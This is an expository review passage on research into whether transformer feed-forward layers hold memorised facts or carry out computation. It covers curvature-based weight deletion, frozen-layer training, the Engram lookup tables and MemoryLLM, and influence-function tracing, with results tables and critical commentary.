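
### Sorting weights by how widely text uses them

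Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this on OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. Loss curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage has high curvature in some directions, because a small change there disrupts the model's recitation, but these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose a direction matters to only one passage in a million and has a curvature of 1,000 for that passage. Its average curvature over all million passages is 0.001, whereas a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage averages 1. Averaged over a large body of text, the directions used for recitation therefore have much lower curvature than the shared ones.

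The full curvature of a 7-billion-parameter model is far too large to compute, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it one weight matrix at a time. Let $a$ be the vector that enters a matrix $W$, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. They averaged $aa^{\top}$ and $gg^{\top}$ over about 20 million tokens and found the eigenvectors of both averages: $v_j$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ for the inputs, and $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ for the gradients. The matrix is then a sum of simple terms,

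$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j .$$

Adding $\varepsilon\, u_i v_j^{\top}$ to $W$ changes its output by $\varepsilon\,(v_j \cdot a)\,u_i$. If we treat $a$ and $g$ as independent, the curvature contributes roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[(g \cdot u_i)^2 (a \cdot v_j)^2\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 \lambda_i \mu_j$$

to the loss, so $\lambda_i\mu_j$ ranks the terms from most to least curved. Merullo and colleagues kept the top terms until they covered 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, and left attention alone.

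They also tested the idea on an image classifier. They had given 10 percent of its training images random labels, so they knew exactly what it had memorised. Deleting the flat directions in two layers reduced the share of these images that the network gave their memorised label from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, and raised the share it gave their true label from 10.5 to 66.5 percent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. So in this network the flat directions did mostly serve memorisation.

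The language model gave a more graded result:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting historical quotations exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Trivia questions with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
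| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |

The edit raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 19.0 to 22.8. This general damage doesn't explain the loss of arithmetic, because another method, trained on examples of passages to forget, raised perplexity slightly more but left the GSM8K score at 61.0 percent. That method also left 60 percent of the quotations intact, since they weren't among its examples.

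In one maths problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original model, including 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

Zhang could reasonably cite the finding that arithmetic, like recitation, depended more on flat directions in the feed-forward layers than logical reasoning did. But the ranking measures how widely the model uses a direction across text, not what the direction does. The model must have memorised both countries' largest cities and companies' chief executives, yet accuracy on the cities hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives fell by 78 percent. The facts about cities are probably much more common in text.

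Sums are rare in ordinary text too, so an exact adder used only for sums would also look flat. Merullo and colleagues accept that the deleted directions might contain precise structure for arithmetic instead of memorised answers. Arithmetic may also be fragile because a small internal error can change a digit, whereas a similar error is less likely to change the answer to a true/false question.

A useful follow-up would recompute the curvature on text made up entirely of sums. An adder's weights should then look highly curved, since every sum uses them, while a table with a separate entry for each sum should still look flat. The current experiment shows that arithmetic relies on fairly specialised feed-forward weights, but not that those weights store answers. The experiment also places the division between recitation and logic inside the feed-forward layers, since the kept and deleted terms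 belong to the same matrices.

### Word associations and information from context

Many researchers separate memory from computation by layer type, placing knowledge in the feed-forward layers and reasoning in attention. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, built a small task that needs both. Each sequence contains a trigger character several times. About half the time, the next character is a target that changes from sequence to sequence. Otherwise it's a "noise" character that is the same in every sequence. If the trigger is q, for example, it might be followed by m or \* in one sequence and by d or \* in another. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the network has to predict the next character. It can learn during training that \* often follows q, but it has to find the m or the d in the sequence itself.

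A two-layer transformer trained on this task gave the noise character a probability of about one half, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the network gave the correct target a probability of about 0.98. The feed-forward layer had stored the fixed association, while second-layer attention put its weight on the target and not on the noise.

They explain this with the first step of gradient descent in a simplified model. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger's vector directly, so it can learn the link to the noise character from a few examples. Attention starts by averaging over the whole sequence, which dilutes the same signal, and it needs a number of examples proportional to vocabulary size. The feed-forward layer therefore learns the association first, although attention can represent it too. In a model without feed-forward layers, attention's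 value matrix stored the association instead.

Pythia-1B, a pretrained model, behaved similarly. After "Madrid is located in", it gave "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.08. Chen and colleagues then trimmed feed-forward weights with an existing method called LASER, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms ranked by size and keeps only the largest. "The" fell to 0.03 and "Spain" rose to 0.30. (Calling this an improvement is a bit generous, because "the" can start a perfectly good answer, such as "the centre of Spain".)

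Trimming also improved some scores on GSM8K, but only when the prompt contained few worked examples:

| Model | One example, full | One example, trimmed | Eight examples, full | Eight examples, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% | 66.1% | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% | 73.6% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

Perhaps trimming suppresses generic continuations, which matters less once eight examples have shown the model what kind of answer to write. The table is weak evidence that feed-forward layers interfere with reasoning, since all three models did slightly worse in the standard eight-example test. Merullo and colleagues also deleted low-ranked parts of feed-forward matrices and saw a large drop on GSM8K, so the effect depends heavily on which parts are removed.

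The division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers also depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Chen and colleagues call a prediction a distributional association if it depends only on the last token, and reasoning if it combines several tokens. Combining tokens requires attention, so all reasoning in this sense does too. By this definition, recalling that Madrid is in Spain counts as reasoning, whereas Merullo and colleagues treat similar questions as tests of memory. To multiply 23 by 17, a model needs attention to bring the numbers together, but its feed-forward layers may still do the multiplication.

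### Training with parts frozen

Preventing a layer from learning is a more direct way to find out what it contributes. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with some of their weights frozen at random starting values. In one version, they froze the query and key matrices, but attention still depended on the input. In another, they replaced the attention weights with the same fixed random pattern for every input. In a third, they froze the feed-forward layers.

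| Network | Unseen ten-digit sums | Finding an item in the text | Memorising random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Frozen queries and keys | 100% | 97.01% | 69% |
| Fixed random attention pattern | 100% | 11.24% | 67% |
| Frozen feed-forward layers | – | 100% | 19% |

The retrieval and memory columns fit the popular view quite well. To find an item in the text, the network needed attention that responds to the input. For memorising 262,144 random pairs, the feed-forward layers mattered most. Freezing them also left fewer weights to train, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, since the network stored only 1.13 bits per trainable weight, compared with 2.25 when the queries and keys were frozen. Attention helped too, because the fully trained network stored at least 2.98 bits per weight. (It memorised every pair, so it may have had room for more.)

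The addition column is a problem for Zhang. With a fixed attention pattern, and leaving aside the rescaling step, all the nonlinear processing happens in the feed-forward layers, and addition requires nonlinear processing. Without it, each units digit's score would be a sum of separate terms for the two input digits. As in the argument about Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons, a network that scored 0 above 5 for both 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 would then also do so for at least one of 0 + 5 and 5 + 0, where the correct digit is 5.

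The feed-forward layers must therefore have done an essential part of the addition. They can't have used a table of whole sums, because Dong and colleagues trained the network on only 50,000 of the roughly $8 \times 10^{19}$ possible pairs of ten-digit numbers and tested it on 4,000 others. Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, but by a rough count about 30 digits in those 4,000 answers depend on three or more neighbouring columns that each add up to 9, and the network got them all right. It may not handle much longer chains, and like the modular addition networks, it was trained only on its task. The addition results also leave out the network with frozen feed-forward layers, so trained attention might have managed the sums as well.

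Parts of a transformer other than the feed-forward layers can also hold memory. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. Each process had its own probabilities for which of ten symbols would follow the current one. A network could predict the next symbol by memorising these probabilities and working out which process had produced the sequence. It could instead count which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which also works for new processes.

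Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. The main memorising circuit used the attention and feed-forward layers of both blocks. Attention pooled evidence about which process was running, and the feed-forward layers helped encode that evidence and turn it into stored probabilities.

The network memorised the processes when the data contained few of them and learned to count when there were many. For numbers in between, it first learned to count and later switched to memorising, the reverse of the order in grokking.

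### Moving lookup into a table

If ordinary feed-forward layers use much of their capacity for lookup, a model with a separate lookup table should have more capacity left for other work. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested such a design, called Engram, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

At each position, Engram uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as keys to select rows from a large table of learned vectors. After "Diana, Princess of Wales", for example, the keys might be "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". There are about $10^{15}$ possible three-token keys, far too many to give each its own row, so a hash function assigns every key to one of a limited number of rows. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. Engram uses eight hash functions because two phrases are unlikely to collide in all of them.

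The selected rows, joined into one vector $e$, depend only on those few tokens. The network then decides how much of the result to use by comparing it with the residual stream vector $h$, which contains information from the wider text:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot W_K e}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\, W_V e .$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ can be close to zero if a phrase has the wrong meaning for the context. The formula leaves out rescaling and a small smoothing step.

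Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each. The first had 72 selectable feed-forward experts in each block. The second had 55 and used the freed parameters for Engram tables in layers 2 and 15. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

The model with the tables did better on nearly every test, with larger gains in reasoning and mathematics than in factual recall. Its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, rose only from 19.2 to 19.4 percent, and its score on TriviaQA rose from 48.8 to 50.7. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, it rose from 50.9 to 55.9. In mathematics, its score rose from 58.4 to 60.6 on GSM8K and from 28.3 to 30.7 on the competition problems in MATH.

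Cheng and colleagues suggest that ordinary models waste their early layers on assembling familiar phrases. They cite an earlier study in which a model took about six layers to get from "Wales" to Princess Diana. With Engram, logit-lens predictions approached the final output at earlier layers, and the vectors after layer 5 resembled those after about layer 12 of the ordinary model. This fits the idea that Engram's table frees later layers for reasoning. But similar vectors don't show what those later layers do, and the comparison used only one large model of each kind.

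Switching the tables off after training left the model with only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual tests, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. The ordinary model learned almost as many facts without a table, so those facts must have been in its usual weights, probably largely in the experts. The switch-off test doesn't prove that the table held the facts themselves. The table may have identified Diana for later layers that supplied the fact, and a network trained with a table will also perform worse without it.

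If a network's experts only looked up short phrases, replacing more of them with a table should not make the network worse. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues found that performance was best when the table held 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are idle for any one token. At about 60 percent, the model was no better than one without a table. So the experts also do something that this kind of table can't, though that could still be a richer kind of lookup. For example, a feed-forward neuron can respond to the topic of a whole paragraph, which a table with three-token keys can't do.

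The gains in mathematics don't have to come from more computation either. If each number and sign is one token, "23 × 17" is a three-token key, and its rows could contain the answer, 391.

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, went further and turned the feed-forward layers themselves into tables. In this design from Apple, every feed-forward layer receives the token's original embedding $x^0$ instead of the residual stream:

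$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x^{l-1}) + \text{FFN}^l(x^{0}) .$$

When a feed-forward layer's output depends only on the current token, its output at "=" is the same in every sum. After training, each layer's output can be calculated and stored for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, so the model no longer needs to run these layers. The layers can hold information about single tokens but can't combine two numbers.

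This change raised perplexity, which would not have happened if feed-forward layers in ordinary models only stored facts about single tokens. With 737 million parameters in each model, perplexity on web text was 19.7 for the ordinary transformer and 22.1 for MemoryLLM. Even a MemoryLLM with 1.2 billion parameters only reached 20.9. The increase is moderate, though, considering that the feed-forward layers no longer had any access to context.

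In a compromise design, Jaiswal and colleagues moved three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a linear module that takes the residual stream as input. With about a billion parameters in total, this design nearly closed the gap. Averaged over web text, much of what feed-forward layers contribute may therefore be replaceable by single-token lookup plus a simple transformation of the context. The result is weak evidence about arithmetic, which is too rare in the text to affect the average much.

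The MemoryLLM paper also reports that feed-forward memory matters more for recall than for reasoning. Halving the feed-forward output in a 1-billion-parameter MemoryLLM lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, from 51.6 to 31.7 percent, but lowered it only from 52.3 to 50.1 percent on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Winogrande questions have two options, however, so the model was close to guessing from the start and its accuracy had little room to fall. The recall tasks also include LAMBADA, whose designers chose passages in which people need the wider context to guess the last word. The split between recall and reasoning is therefore less clear than it looks.

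### Tracing answers to training documents

Training data can also help distinguish memory from general skill. If a model retrieves a stored fact, its answer should depend largely on training documents that state the fact. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) looks for such documents among those that influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

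Retraining a model without each document in turn would be impossibly expensive, so they estimated the effect with influence functions. Let $f$ be the log-probability of the model's answer, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ the loss on document $x$, and $H$ the matrix of the training loss's curvature. Giving the document slightly more weight in training would change $f$ at the rate

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(x) .$$

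They approximated $H$ much as Merullo and colleagues did. In a separate check on fine-tuning data, removing the highest-scoring documents lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions asked for two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope between two points, or the solution of a linear equation. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the sample.

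Ruis and colleagues found that a document that helped with one mathematical question also tended to help with others of the same type, in three of the four combinations of model and task. For questions about slopes, the most influential documents often included code or formulas for calculating them. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Single documents also usually influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many examples instead of retrieving answers.

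This is good evidence against one simple kind of memorisation, in which a model copies its solution from a page with the same problem. It's much weaker evidence that a procedure runs inside the network. The scores cover the entire written answer, which for (7 − 4) × 7 includes a sentence about evaluating the brackets first, then 7 − 4 = 3, then 3 × 7 = 21. A document that explains brackets can make all those words more likely. The model may have learned from such a document to write the right steps, and still get 21 from a stored multiplication table.

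Such a table would also be hard to detect with influence scores. Thousands of documents contain 3 × 7 = 21, and if each strengthened the entry a little, none would necessarily rank near the top. A rule of thumb, such as one for the last digit of a product, would also draw on many documents and help with many questions. Broad, weak influence is therefore about equally consistent with stored tables of small results, heuristics and procedures.

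The estimates bear on Zhang's claim in one way, because they count only influence that passes through feed-forward weights. Documents about procedures evidently shape those weights in ways that help with new numbers. But Ruis and colleagues didn't measure attention weights, so the estimates can't show that feed-forward layers matter more than attention.

An experiment can change the training data instead of estimating its influence. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on sequences generated by explicit algorithms improves particular algorithmic skills after fine-tuning, and that the benefit depends on the type of sequence. This supports the view that examples of procedures teach the network something reusable, but that could be a way of routing information between positions rather than the algorithm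 that generated the training data.
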